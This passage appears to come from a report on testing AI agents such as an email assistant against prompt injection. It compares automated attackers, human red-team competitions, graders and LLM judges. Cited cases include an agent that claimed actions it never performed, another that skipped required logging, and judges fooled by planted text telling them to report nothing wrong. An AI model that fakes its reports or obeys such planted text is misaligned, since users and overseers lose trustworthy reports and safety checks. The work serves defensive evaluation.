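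AUTOPI has an obvious advantage in this comparison because it builds its attacks from the same taxonomy used to measure their variety. Damianakis and Psounis tried to make the comparison fair by having three independent calls to Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful text with the attacker's identity hidden. They counted a technique only if at least two of the labels agreed. In samples of 98 successes from each attacker, AUTOPI's sweep covered an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. They also compared the texts without the taxonomy, using similarity measures from two language models. The sweep's texts were slightly more varied on one measure, and PIMiner's were more varied on the other.

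These checks suggest that the sweep is broader, but its lead over PIMiner is smaller than 31 to 22. The lead over CtH is more convincing because it holds at equal sample sizes, and because CtH's many extra successes gave CtH more chances to show a new technique.

With equal compute, the sweep used about 7.5 GPU-minutes for each scenario it broke, compared with about 3.8 for CtH, including CtH's training. Each of the sweep's attempts takes little compute, but many use techniques that rarely work, and 54 of the 132 sub-techniques never produced a success.

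Results were weaker on a more robust model and on another benchmark. Against Haiku 5.5, the sweep used about 44,500 runs to break only two more scenarios than the standard attack. It covered nine techniques, compared with seven for CtH. The count is low because most techniques failed, even though AUTOPI worked through the taxonomy in every scenario that survived.

On the competition's 41 scenarios, with Qwen3.6-35B as the agent, the sweep broke 14, PIMiner 16 and CtH 15. Eight successful attacks covered an average of 8.8 techniques for the sweep and 16.9 for PIMiner. PIMiner's attacks combine about five techniques each and the sweep's fewer than two, so a few of PIMiner's attacks can cover much of the technique list. The model writing AUTOPI's attacks also declined some of the goals, so the average surviving scenario received 378 attempts instead of 529.

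### More techniques in the same scenarios

The sweep covered more techniques but added no scenarios, because the user tasks, the attacker's goals and the places for the planted text came from the benchmarks.

Running many attacks on each scenario means that a fixed number of runs covers fewer scenarios. On Qwen3.6-35B, the sweep took about 305,400 runs over 946 scenarios, or 323 per scenario, and up to 94% of those runs were on scenarios it never broke. At that rate, 6,000 runs would cover about 19 scenarios. The 31 successful techniques are a total for the whole benchmark. AUTOPI stops at the first success in each scenario, so the developer learns of at most one successful attack there and doesn't know whether others would still work once it is blocked.

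A tester could cover more scenarios in less depth by spreading the sub-techniques across them. If each of the 946 scenarios got six sub-techniques, with one attempt for each, the test would take 5,676 runs and try every sub-technique about 43 times. This would give a rough estimate of how well each sub-technique works on average, but six attempts are far too few to show whether a particular scenario is safe.

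The 946 scenarios also show that targeted attacks don't always cover fewer scenarios in absolute terms. Gray Swan's public tests of cheating, which need no attacker, use 25 scenarios. With enough computing power, an attacker can work through a large benchmark, though AgentDojo is less varied than one would expect from its size.

Even attack techniques are hard to cover with a general search. In the Gemini 3.8 Flash tests that Damianakis and Psounis cite from Google's report, the attacker limited to one technique broke 64% of the scenarios, while the general attacker broke 40%. The restricted attacker therefore broke scenarios that the general one missed, and these made up at least 24% of the total.

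Assuming both attackers had the same 150 attempts, a search restricted to one technique can reveal more than an unrestricted one, but only if the tester chooses the right technique. A tester who doesn't know the agent's weakest point would need to run a separate search for each of the 34 techniques. At 150 attempts each, a single scenario could take 5,100 runs.

### Which causes a tester can avoid

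Adaptive attacks inevitably use some runs on failed attempts, and a faster attacker reduces that number only when the agent is weak. If the attacker in the earlier example broke every breakable scenario on its first attempt (m = 1), coverage would rise from 182 scenarios to 377 when 10% of scenarios survive. When 90% survive, coverage would stay at about 44, because nearly all the runs go to the surviving scenarios.

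Training an attacker in advance can reduce the number of scenarios it fails to break, but this also has limits. Training let CtH break four times as many scenarios as the standard attack on its first attempt against Qwen3.6-35B, but it broke only five of 97 against Haiku 5.5. The surest way to cover more scenarios on an agent that is hard to break is to stop attacking each one sooner and accept that some of those left unbroken are breakable.

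Targeted attacks also inherently need a defined harm, since that is what makes them targeted. But people don't have to define each harm themselves, because ASPIRE can propose harms and write scenarios as long as a rule can detect each harm's effect. A changed bank transfer is easy to detect with a rule, while a summary that leaves out an email it should have included is much harder.

A tester can choose to reuse attacks that have worked or try a wider range of techniques. Trying more techniques loses the fewest successes when the tester has no good attack to start from. AgentDojo comes with a strong standard attack. With 529 attempts per scenario on Qwen3.6-35B, rewriting that attack broke 67.0% of the scenarios, while the sweep, which used more techniques, broke 42.9%. On the competition's scenarios, the same standard attack never worked unchanged. Rewriting it broke 12 scenarios, and the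 sweep broke 14.

Researchers focus on a few threat models by convention. They could change this, but their results would be somewhat harder to compare. The owner of a single product has less need for such comparisons. The email assistant's owner could write scenarios for calendar invitations, attachments and text that the user pastes in, and add a check for runs that use far more tokens than usual.

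## People as attackers and as graders

The owner of the email assistant could also hire people to attack it or to grade its runs. Someone who is good at one job may be poor at the other. An attacker needs to find only one input that works and can fail many times before that, losing only time and money, whereas a grader has to judge every run correctly, including the dull ones.

### Hundreds of people against one search

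Nasr and colleagues compared people with automated search on 29 scenarios that both attacked. Each scenario combined an AgentDojo task, an attacker goal, a model and a defense. Together, the participants broke all 29, while the search broke 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search.

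The 100% figure comes from pooling. A scenario counts as broken if anyone succeeded, and up to about 500 people tried each one, while the search ran only once. Suppose each person has just a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 people succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

A crowd of mostly unsuccessful attackers can therefore break almost everything. Nasr and colleagues expect that repeating the search would also help a lot, because its results vary greatly between runs.

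Comparing the search with individuals is fairer, but three people are too few to represent human attackers, and they didn't put equal effort into every scenario. They also didn't know whether a defense was in place, while the search received the detectors' confidence scores. The comparison dates from October 2025, before OpenAI trained GPT-Red, so it is weak evidence of how people compare with the best automated attackers now.

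The same competition shows why the share of human attempts that succeed is a poor measure of a defense. When the organizers added the PromptGuard detector to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%, and it also rose for four of the other five models. Since a filter that blocks suspicious text shouldn't make an agent easier to fool, the people who attacked the defended version were probably more skilled or already knew what worked.

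### Crucible: scripts against work by hand

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges from Crucible, a website where anyone can practice attacking AI systems. Most of the challenges are chat puzzles in which the player has to make a chatbot reveal a secret string of characters.

People who used automation on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Fewer than 2% of individual messages succeeded. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 messages and manual ones averaged 8, so trying more often may explain much of the advantage. One script made 614 attempts to read a hidden database table called "concessions" and finally succeeded by misspelling it as "confessions". On another puzzle, a person got the secret on the 12th attempt by asking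 the chatbot for the answer to a riddle.

Manual solutions were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones. This difference partly reflects how the team classified the sessions. They couldn't see who had used a script, so they inferred it from the number, timing and content of the messages, with help from LLM judges. One of their first rules labeled any session of ten or fewer messages as manual, so a script that succeeded within ten messages could have counted as a quick manual solution. Mulla and colleagues also point out that few people would bother to write a script for a puzzle they can solve in five minutes.

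The difference in success rates has a similar problem, because people chose their own method. Those who write scripts may be more skilled or persistent, which would make automation look better than it is. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the choice of challenges probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but on many of them only a handful of people used automation. More than half of the "automated" cases also included some work by hand. These succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones, perhaps because people switched methods after the first one failed.

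Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and produced the study, sells automated testing, so it has a financial interest in the result. The study also provides little evidence about the email assistant, because most of the puzzles involve no tools and the attacker talks to the model directly.

### Many attempts on few scenarios

Two large competitions on Gray Swan's platform did test agents with tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the first, held in March and April 2025, and Dziemian and colleagues reported on the second in 2026. The last two rows of the table show the average number of attempts per scenario and per scenario-model pair.

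| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios in the results | 44 | 37 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per scenario | about 40,900 | about 7,340 |
| Attempts per scenario and model | about 1,860 | about 590 |

The second competition had 41 scenarios, but its organizers left four pilot scenarios out of the results. Three of the 13 models couldn't process images and faced only 29 of the remaining 37 scenarios. Dividing the attempts by all 41 scenarios and 13 models gives about 510 for each combination of scenario and model, which understates how heavily participants attacked each one.

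In both competitions, participants tested a few scenarios in great depth. At 100 attempts per scenario and model, the first competition's 1.8 million attempts would have covered about 818 scenarios instead of 44. For weak models, 100 attempts might often have been enough to make them fail. When the organizers later replayed a selection of the best attacks, most models failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. But those attacks came from the competition, and someone starting without them would need more attempts.

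Finding a robust model's failures takes more attempts. In the second competition, participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios but Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13, after about 12,000 attempts on Opus, or roughly 320 per scenario. With a limit of 100 attempts per scenario, they would probably have missed some of those 13.

Covering 818 scenarios would also require writing them. Prizes can narrow coverage further. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, $200 went to the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which rewarded people for continuing to attack scenarios that somebody had already broken.

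A large crowd may also supply less variety than its size suggests. In the second competition, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The template that worked most widely, in 21 scenarios and on nine models, told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. A single participant wrote all 63 versions of it that Dziemian and colleagues found in their sample.

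Testers can reuse good human attacks on other models, though. Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 44 sampled attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester with a few skilled attackers may therefore get more reusable attacks by having them attack the most robust model available.

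### Rubrics and expertise

Graders need to know what counts as failure. A rubric defines this in a written list of criteria, often with a description of what each score means. Graders asked whether the email assistant's summary is good will each apply a personal standard, so the owner can instead ask about facts they can all check, such as whether the summary mentions every email with a deadline this week.

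The second competition used rubrics to score how well the agent concealed an attack. In one scenario, an agent that obeyed the planted instruction scored 4 to 6 if it showed some awareness that the instruction was suspicious, and 7 or 8 if it obeyed confidently and showed none. An LLM judge applied these rubrics, but people can use the same format.

Graders may still interpret the same words differently, so researchers often have them grade practice cases and discuss their disagreements. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators classified why language models had failed. They agreed on 71.4% of 21 cases before their discussion. Afterwards, they agreed on 88.2% of cases for one kind of label and 83.3% for another. The size of the improvement is very uncertain because the first figure comes from only 21 cases.

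A strict rubric can also stop people from reporting problems it doesn't cover. In the comparison with the Agent-Testing Agent, the ten annotators wrote free-form notes and complained about tone, which the automated system hadn't tested. A checklist with no item for tone and no room for comments would not have recorded those complaints.

Anyone can see that the assistant deleted an email, but judging medical advice takes a clinician, and judging a subtle change to code takes a programmer. Since experts' time is scarce, the first competition used them only for appeals. Nasr and colleagues also had human judges hear appeals, after finding that AgentDojo's automatic check sometimes failed. But appeals mainly catch attacks that the grader wrongly rejected, because participants have no reason to report attacks that it wrongly accepted.

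### How often graders agree

Researchers usually estimate how reliable graders are by having several people grade the same runs. The share of verdicts on which they agree can be misleading, because people who rarely report a failure will agree on most runs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two graders each mark 10 of the same 100 runs as failures. If they chose those runs at random, they would agree on about 82% of the 100 runs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa measures the same thing for three or more graders.

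Several studies from 2026 measured how well people agreed when they assessed agents' runs. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten graduate researchers audited 619 failed runs by computer-using agents to find the decisive mistake in each. Their agreement reached 98.6%, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88. The table shows results from three other studies. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labeled the errors in 42 failed runs on reasoning tasks, using 17 categories. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 graduate students looked for the step that caused each failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used three annotators per run for the same task.

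| Study | What the graders decided | Average steps per run | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AlphaDiana* | Which kinds of error occurred | – | 86.8% | 0.47 |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | Which step caused the failure | 29 | 91.2% | 0.91 |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | Which step caused the failure | 120 | 66.7% | 0.67 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which step caused the failure | 156 | 40.3% | – |

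*AlphaDiana* shows how much chance can inflate raw agreement. Its two annotators agreed 86.8% of the time, but their kappa of 0.47 implies that they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. Chance agreement that high is plausible, since most of the 17 categories probably don't apply to any particular run.

People can disagree widely about where a run went wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only half of the grader pairs chose steps within five of each other, and 38.1% chose steps more than 20 apart. One reason is that a failed run usually contains many mistakes. Qi and colleagues found an average of 7.6 mistakes per run in 50 failed runs, most of which the agent later repaired. *How2Everything* (2026) found a similar problem in written instructions. Its annotators agreed so poorly on where the first failure occurred that the team asked only whether there was one.

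The email assistant's owner can estimate how often it fails just by knowing whether each run failed, but a developer who wants to fix it also needs to know where the runs went wrong.

### Long runs and shared drafts

Agreement was lower on the longer runs, but length may not be the only cause. The longer runs in the study by Qi and colleagues were coding tasks, which are harder to follow than customer-service conversations. The coding figures also overstate agreement because they exclude the 24 of 110 runs on which no two annotators chose the same step. Including those runs lowers agreement from 66.7% to about 52%.

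Fatigue probably adds to the difficulty, although none of these studies measured it separately. At 15 seconds per step, a run of 156 steps takes 39 minutes to read. The dataset behind *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, contains more than 63,000 steps, which would take one person over 260 hours to read at that speed. A tester can measure fatigue by giving graders some of the same runs at the beginning and end of a long session and comparing their verdicts.

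*Failure as a Process* used Claude Opus 4.6 to draft the labels to save time, and two people then reviewed each failed run independently. Their agreement was high, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94, but both had seen the same draft. If they tended to accept it, they would agree even where it was wrong, and tired reviewers may be especially likely to accept it.

The annotators in the study by Qi and colleagues also saw suggestions from three models and details of why the run had failed the benchmark. This may help explain why they agreed so much more often than the graders in the study by Zhang and colleagues, who saw a model's factual summary of the run but no suggested cause. Qi and colleagues found that individual models' suggestions matched the final human label at rates from 31.4% to 76.8%. The annotators didn't simply copy one model, but these rates don't show what they would have chosen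 without suggestions. A better test would be to withhold the suggestions from a random group of annotators.

### Human labels as a reference

Graders who work independently can still agree on a wrong grade. If two people read the assistant's summary but neither checks the sent folder, both may pass a run in which the assistant leaked a sign-in code. Agreement shows that graders apply a standard consistently, but the standard may be wrong or the graders may lack some of the evidence.

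The final label also depends on how the study combines the graders' verdicts. When Qi and colleagues counted mistakes in their 50 runs, they recorded a mistake only if all three annotators found it. Suppose each annotator catches 80% of real mistakes, independently of the others. All three would catch the same mistake 0.8³, or about 51%, of the time, while at least two would catch it about 90% of the time. Requiring unanimity reduces false alarms but misses many more mistakes, so two studies with equally good graders could report very different numbers of mistakes if they combine verdicts differently.

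Studies also tend to discard the cases that people can't settle. Zhang and colleagues had two experts review disagreements, then removed 60 of 1,200 runs for problems such as unresolved ambiguity or weak evidence. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but a grader may do well on them and worse on ordinary runs, which include unclear cases.

Errors in human labels also limit what a comparison with people can show. If the labels are right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect grader will match only 90% of them, while a grader that makes the same mistakes as the people could match all of them. Human labels are still useful for checking other graders, but someone should review the disagreements before deciding which side made the mistake.

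### Experts write the criteria, machines apply them

Experts can contribute without reading every run. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) proposes that they do most of their work before testing begins. They describe the agent's field, write difficult situations for the agent, define several grading roles, such as a privacy specialist, and state what evidence supports a failing verdict. They also decide what happens if the testing system breaks down. Language models then play a difficult user and grade the results. The experts' work can be reused for later versions of the agent.

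Bousetouane tried this in code generation, financial advice and medical triage. The study tested 47 combinations of a field, an agent and a grading model, each with ten runs of 50 turns, or 23,500 turns in total. One financial agent was supposed to record every substantive discussion of money, but it had such discussions on 40 turns and called the recording tool only 10 times. A coding agent claimed on 8 of 50 turns to have done something for which it had made no tool call. Both agents' replies looked helpful, and the failures were visible only in the tool calls.

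Bousetouane treats these failures as objective because a program can compare the agent's claims and duties with its tool calls. That comparison is objective, but someone or something must first decide which discussions were substantive and which sentences were claims. For example, Bousetouane quotes "I'll verify" as a false claim, but it is a promise rather than a claim to have done something.

Even with the experts' guidelines, different models also graded differently. The smallest grading model, with 4 billion parameters, gave a median score of 7.76 out of 10, while the largest, with 120 billion, gave 6.27. Not every model graded every combination, so differences in what they graded could explain part of the gap.

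The economic argument is that experts do the writing once, while the cost of reviewing runs by hand grows with every run. Let C_c be the cost of writing the criteria and situations, C_h the cost of a full human review of one run, and C_e the cost of running the automated test once. If a share r of the runs still needs a human review, at a cost of C_r each, the automated approach becomes cheaper after

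N* = C_c / (C_h − C_e − r × C_r) runs.

Suppose the writing takes 100 hours, a full review takes one hour, and each automated run costs as much as 0.1 hours of an expert's time. If 20% of the runs still need an hour's review, the approach breaks even after 100/(1 − 0.1 − 0.2), or about 143 runs. If 80% still need review, it breaks even after 1,000 runs.

The formula compares only costs, so the comparison is fair only if the automated verdicts are as good as the experts' own. Bousetouane, who works for the company that makes the testing system, hasn't yet compared the system's scores with those of human experts. The study also didn't test a version without the experts' material, so it can't show how much that material helped.

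The owner of the email assistant could check the first of these points by having an expert grade a random sample of runs without seeing the automated verdicts. The sample should include runs that passed, because reviewing only flagged runs would reveal false alarms but not missed failures.

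## Language models as judges

Bousetouane's system, Petri, the Agent-Testing Agent and OpenAI's replay of past conversations all use a language model to grade each run. An LLM judge is faster than a person and doesn't get tired on long runs. But attacks are harder to judge than ordinary runs because they produce unusual outputs and give the judge many chances to make a mistake.

### What a judge receives and returns

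*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) describes an ordinary LLM judge as a function of the item to be judged, such as a response or a trajectory, and the context, which can include a rubric, a reference answer and graded examples. The judge returns a score, a preference between two candidates or a written critique.

For the email assistant, the judge might receive the user's request and the trajectory, and be asked whether the assistant sent the sign-in code to an outsider. It would answer yes or no, perhaps with a reason. If the trajectory leaves out the tool calls, the judge has only the assistant's account of what it did.

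Testers use two kinds of judge. One is a safety classifier, a model trained on labeled responses only for grading. The other is a general chat model with grading instructions in its prompt. The chat model is easier to adapt to a new kind of failure.

### Checking a judge against people

Testers validate a judge by having people label a sample of outputs and comparing those labels with the judge's verdicts. The comparison gives the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that are real failures, and its recall, which is the share of real failures that the judge flags.

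Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) recommend checking whether a judge is consistent with itself before comparing its verdicts with people's. If it is inconsistent, they suggest a more detailed rubric, written reasoning before the verdict, or a five- or seven-point rating scale. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a judge that always picks the longer answer is also consistent.

LLM judges are known to prefer long answers. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) also lists sensitivity to prompt wording, a preference for the judge's own outputs, and confidence that doesn't match accuracy. A judge's quality also varies by task. Bavaresco (2025) compared 11 models with human labels on 20 datasets and found that agreement depended on the property being judged, the labelers' expertise, and whether a person or a model had written the text. A judge that performs well on summaries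 therefore still needs checking on agents' runs.

The choice of judge can greatly change a result. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on the same 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests, each labeled by three people. The first judge is HarmBench's classifier, and the responses come from the set its developers used to validate it. The other three are small chat models. The majority label was "harmful" for about 45% of the responses. The share of responses each judge flagged, shown in the table, is calculated from Gao's precision and recall figures.

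| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

So a researcher could report an attack success rate of 53% or 3% for the same responses. The chat models are small and date from 2024, and Gao didn't tune the prompts, so a current model with a good prompt would probably miss much less. Precision alone would have been a poor guide, because the judge with the highest precision missed more than 80% of the harmful responses.

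### A Coin Flip for Safety

The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of the responses in Gao's test. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the outputs of attacks and found much lower accuracy. They argue that validation results don't carry over to these outputs because attacks distort the text, target models write in different styles, and some harms are harder to judge than others.

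The attacks targeted four open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3-32B) with harmful requests from HarmBench. The methods included direct prompting, GCG and a variant of it, and best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request. The judges included the HarmBench classifier and JailJudge, both models built to detect harmful responses.

People labeled only the outputs that a third judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, because most of the rest were refusals or irrelevant text. The team labeled 2,370 outputs, and labelers it hired, who had to pass a ten-question quiz, labeled another 4,272. They rated each output from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The team reviewed 90 of the hired labelers' ratings and agreed with 95% of those ratings on whether the output was harmful.

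The paper's summary of these labels lists 1,437 outputs as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the total of 6,642. The counts are probably right and the percentages switched. According to the paper, the number of outputs falls with each step up the scale, so ratings 1 and 2 must include at least 40% of the outputs, and the harmless share can't be 22%. If so, nearly four in five of the outputs that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless.

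Schwinn and colleagues measured accuracy on 2,746 outputs, chosen so that half were harmful for every pair of attack and target. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-3-27B. Changing the cutoff between harmful and harmless scores didn't help much. A useful judge should usually give a random harmful output a higher score than a random harmless one. On Llama's outputs, JailJudge did so between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

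Using several judges helped little, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On some harmful requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. When every other judge was wrong about an output, the remaining judge was right as little as 17% of the time. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the remaining judge would have been just as accurate when the others were wrong as when they were right.

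### What "near chance" means here

The headline result is based only on labeled outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged. These exclude the plain refusals that judges classify easily, so the result does not show that judges get half of all verdicts wrong. StrongREJECT itself would score exactly 50% on the balanced set, since it flagged every output in it.

A judge can have high accuracy in ordinary validation even if its verdicts are nearly random on the outputs that determine the attack success rate. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are plain refusals and 100 are difficult cases, half of them harmful. A judge that gets every refusal right and guesses on the rest will be right about 950 times, or 95% of the time, but only about half of the 50 or so outputs it flags will be harmful.

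The selection also makes it hard to tell how much of the problem comes from attacks. Direct prompting involves no attack, yet its outputs were among the hardest for Llama-3.1-8B to judge. This suggests that difficult, borderline answers explain at least part of the low accuracy, whether or not an attack produced them. Because nobody labeled the outputs that StrongREJECT passed, there is no measure of how many harmful ones it missed.

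The results may not apply to the email assistant either. The targets and judges are older open models, far weaker than a judge built on a current leading model, and the tasks are chats. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful enough to count is often a matter of degree. A judge that reads the email assistant's complete tool calls has an easier task when it only needs to check whether an email with the sign-in code went to the attacker. Deciding whether a summary conceals something is closer to what Schwinn and colleagues studied.

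To reduce these errors, Schwinn and colleagues also selected the 41 harmful requests on which judges did best. Average accuracy rose to 70%, from a baseline the paper gives as both 57% and 53%. Testing only on these requests would make results more reliable but cover fewer harms, and a judge that is wrong on 30% of the difficult cases still needs checking.

### 150 chances to be wrong

As in the earlier example with 800 attempts, long searches multiply the errors of even a much better judge. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean runs (a false-positive rate of 1%) and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 150 attempts on an agent that never fails is

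1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.

| False-positive rate per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 150 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

A judge's false positives distort results most when the agent is robust. If an attacker breaks ten of 100 scenarios and the judge wrongly records 78% of the other 90 as broken, the reported success rate is 80% instead of 10%. The share of false successes would stay below 5% only if the judge wrongly flagged no more than about one clean run in 2,900.

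False successes also stop the search early. In a scenario that can't be broken, the attacker would make about 78 attempts on average instead of 150, so the test would look cheaper as well as more successful. In a scenario that can be broken, a false success may end the search before it finds the real weakness.

Real errors aren't independent, which can reduce or increase the number of false successes. If the judge's mistakes all come from a few scenarios that it always misjudges, more attempts add few new false successes. But a search that uses the judge's scores tends to keep whatever scores well, including attempts that the judge scored well by mistake, as Nasr and colleagues saw when their attacker learned to repeat a phrase.

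Schwinn and colleagues didn't find clear evidence of such learning. As the attacks progressed, human ratings of harm stayed about the same, and the judges' scores didn't rise consistently. The effect of many attempts was clearer. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate before they corrected for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards. With 10,000 attempts per request, even a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would produce about ten false successes.

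### Confirming successes

The simplest remedy is to rerun the agent with the same text after each flagged run and count a success only if the judge flags the second run too. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false success falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000 per attempt, or 1.5% over 150 attempts. This adds only about 1.5 runs for each scenario in which the agent never breaks.

However, requiring an attack to succeed again on a single rerun can reject real attacks. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail that rerun 70% of the time. If the tester instead allows five reruns and requires only one to succeed, 83% of such attacks pass, but the chance of a false success over 150 attempts rises to about 7%.

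Reruns don't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time. For example, if the assistant quotes the planted instruction to warn the user, the judge might mistake the quotation for obedience, and would probably do so again on the next run. A person should therefore read the flagged runs, or at least a random sample of them. In the example with 100 scenarios, that means reading about 80 runs, far fewer than the thousands of attempts that produced them. If the reviewer rejects a success, the search should resume, because the scenario may still have a real weakness.

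### Correcting for precision

When a judge reports too many successful attacks to read, a tester can label a sample of them and correct the total. If the judge reports a success rate of 60% and only half of the attacks it counts as successful really are, the corrected rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%.

This correction assumes one flagged output per scenario. If the search continues after the first success, several flagged outputs make it more likely that at least one is real. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) follows Schwinn and colleagues in estimating this chance as

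1 − (1 − p)ᴷ,

where p is the judge's precision and K the number of flagged outputs for a scenario. The corrected success rate is the average over all scenarios. With a precision of 22%, one flagged output gives a 22% chance of a real success, and five give 71%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise collecting several flagged outputs instead of stopping at the first. But the formula treats the outputs as independent. If all five repeat one trick that fools the judge, the chance is much lower than 71%.

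A judge's precision also depends on how often the target fails, so precision measured on one test can't be applied to another. Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision on a human-labeled sample of the same data. Using precision from different data can give a large error. In Gao's data, where 45% of the responses were harmful, the HarmBench classifier had a precision of 83.5% and wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. If a more robust model produced harmful responses 1% of the time, the same error rates would give a reported success rate of about 17% and a precision of about 6%. Multiplying that reported rate by the original 83.5% would give 14%, which is 14 times the true rate.

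Correcting for precision removes only false alarms. To estimate how many failures the judge missed, the tester also needs human labels for a random sample of the outputs the judge passed. For judges like the two Qwen models in Gao's test, missed failures are by far the larger error.

### Keeping the judge out of the search

A tester can also prevent the attacker from learning the judge's weaknesses by hiding the scores. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) let an attacker model see the target's replies but never the scores. Three judges separately graded each reply from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if at least two gave it a 4 or more. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a successful attack. This sample is too small to show how much hiding the scores helped. The three judges were also the same models as the three targets, so each graded its own replies as well as the others'.

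Hiding the scores from the attacker doesn't remove the problem of repeated attempts either. Each conversation continued until the judges declared a success or ten rounds had passed, so the judges had up to ten chances to err. Hiding the scores also makes the search less effective because the attacker can't learn from near misses. A compromise is to let one judge guide the search and have a different grader give the final verdict. Hofer and colleagues did this with an LLM judge and a program. Using two LLM judges is a weaker safeguard because they may share the same blind spots.

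### Text that manipulates the judge

Changing or adding text can make a judge miss a harmful response. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), restyling harmful responses raised the share that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points, and attacks aimed at a judge made it classify every response as safe. Gao added harmless framing around unchanged harmful responses. At least one framing reversed the verdict on 57% to 100% of the harmful responses that the three chat models had caught, compared with 3.4% for the HarmBench classifier. But an attack that used the classifier's weights reversed its verdict in 21 of 30 cases, so testers can't assume that a public classifier will withstand a determined attacker.

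*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) presents RobustJudge, a system for testing how well judges resist manipulation. According to the paper, attacks can change a judge's verdicts, and existing evaluation methods are piecemeal. The judges graded translation, code and answers to knowledge questions, so the results show that people can manipulate judges of quality, but they don't directly measure how well judges of harm resist manipulation.

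This matters more for agents than for chatbots because the trajectory contains text from outsiders. If the judge reads the email assistant's whole run, it also reads the attacker's email. The attacker could use that email to instruct any model that reads it to report that nothing went wrong. The tester can reduce this risk by showing the judge only the tool calls and the final message. But then the judge loses context, and the attacker may still control part of what the assistant writes.

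### Judges that inspect the environment

Agent judges can look for evidence missing from the record, which a judge that only reads the record can't find. At each step, the judge chooses a check, such as opening the sent folder, adds the result to its earlier findings, and decides whether to continue or give its verdict. According to You and colleagues, a system qualifies as an agent judge only if it obtains evidence, verifies something specific or reassesses a judgment in light of another check, so asking several models for the same overall score doesn't count.

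*AJ-Bench* compares judges with and without tools on 516 runs from 155 tasks, which include web research, file and database work, and office software. The benchmark replays the agent's actions to recreate the final state, which the judge can inspect. With tools, GPT-5 mini's average F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 on a scale of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. But a stronger model can make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without them, higher than GPT-5 mini with them.

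In this benchmark, F1 measures how well judges identify successful runs. A judge can raise its F1 by recognizing more successes without catching more failures, and missed failures matter for safety. The table shows the share of failed runs that each judge wrongly passed, first by reading alone and then with tools.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 42% → 38% | 50% → 49% |
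| Databases | 46% → 35% | 70% → 57% |
| Presentations | 14% → 16% | 11% → 11% |
| Text documents | 39% → 28% | 39% → 28% |
| Spreadsheets | 37% → 9% | 33% → 19% |

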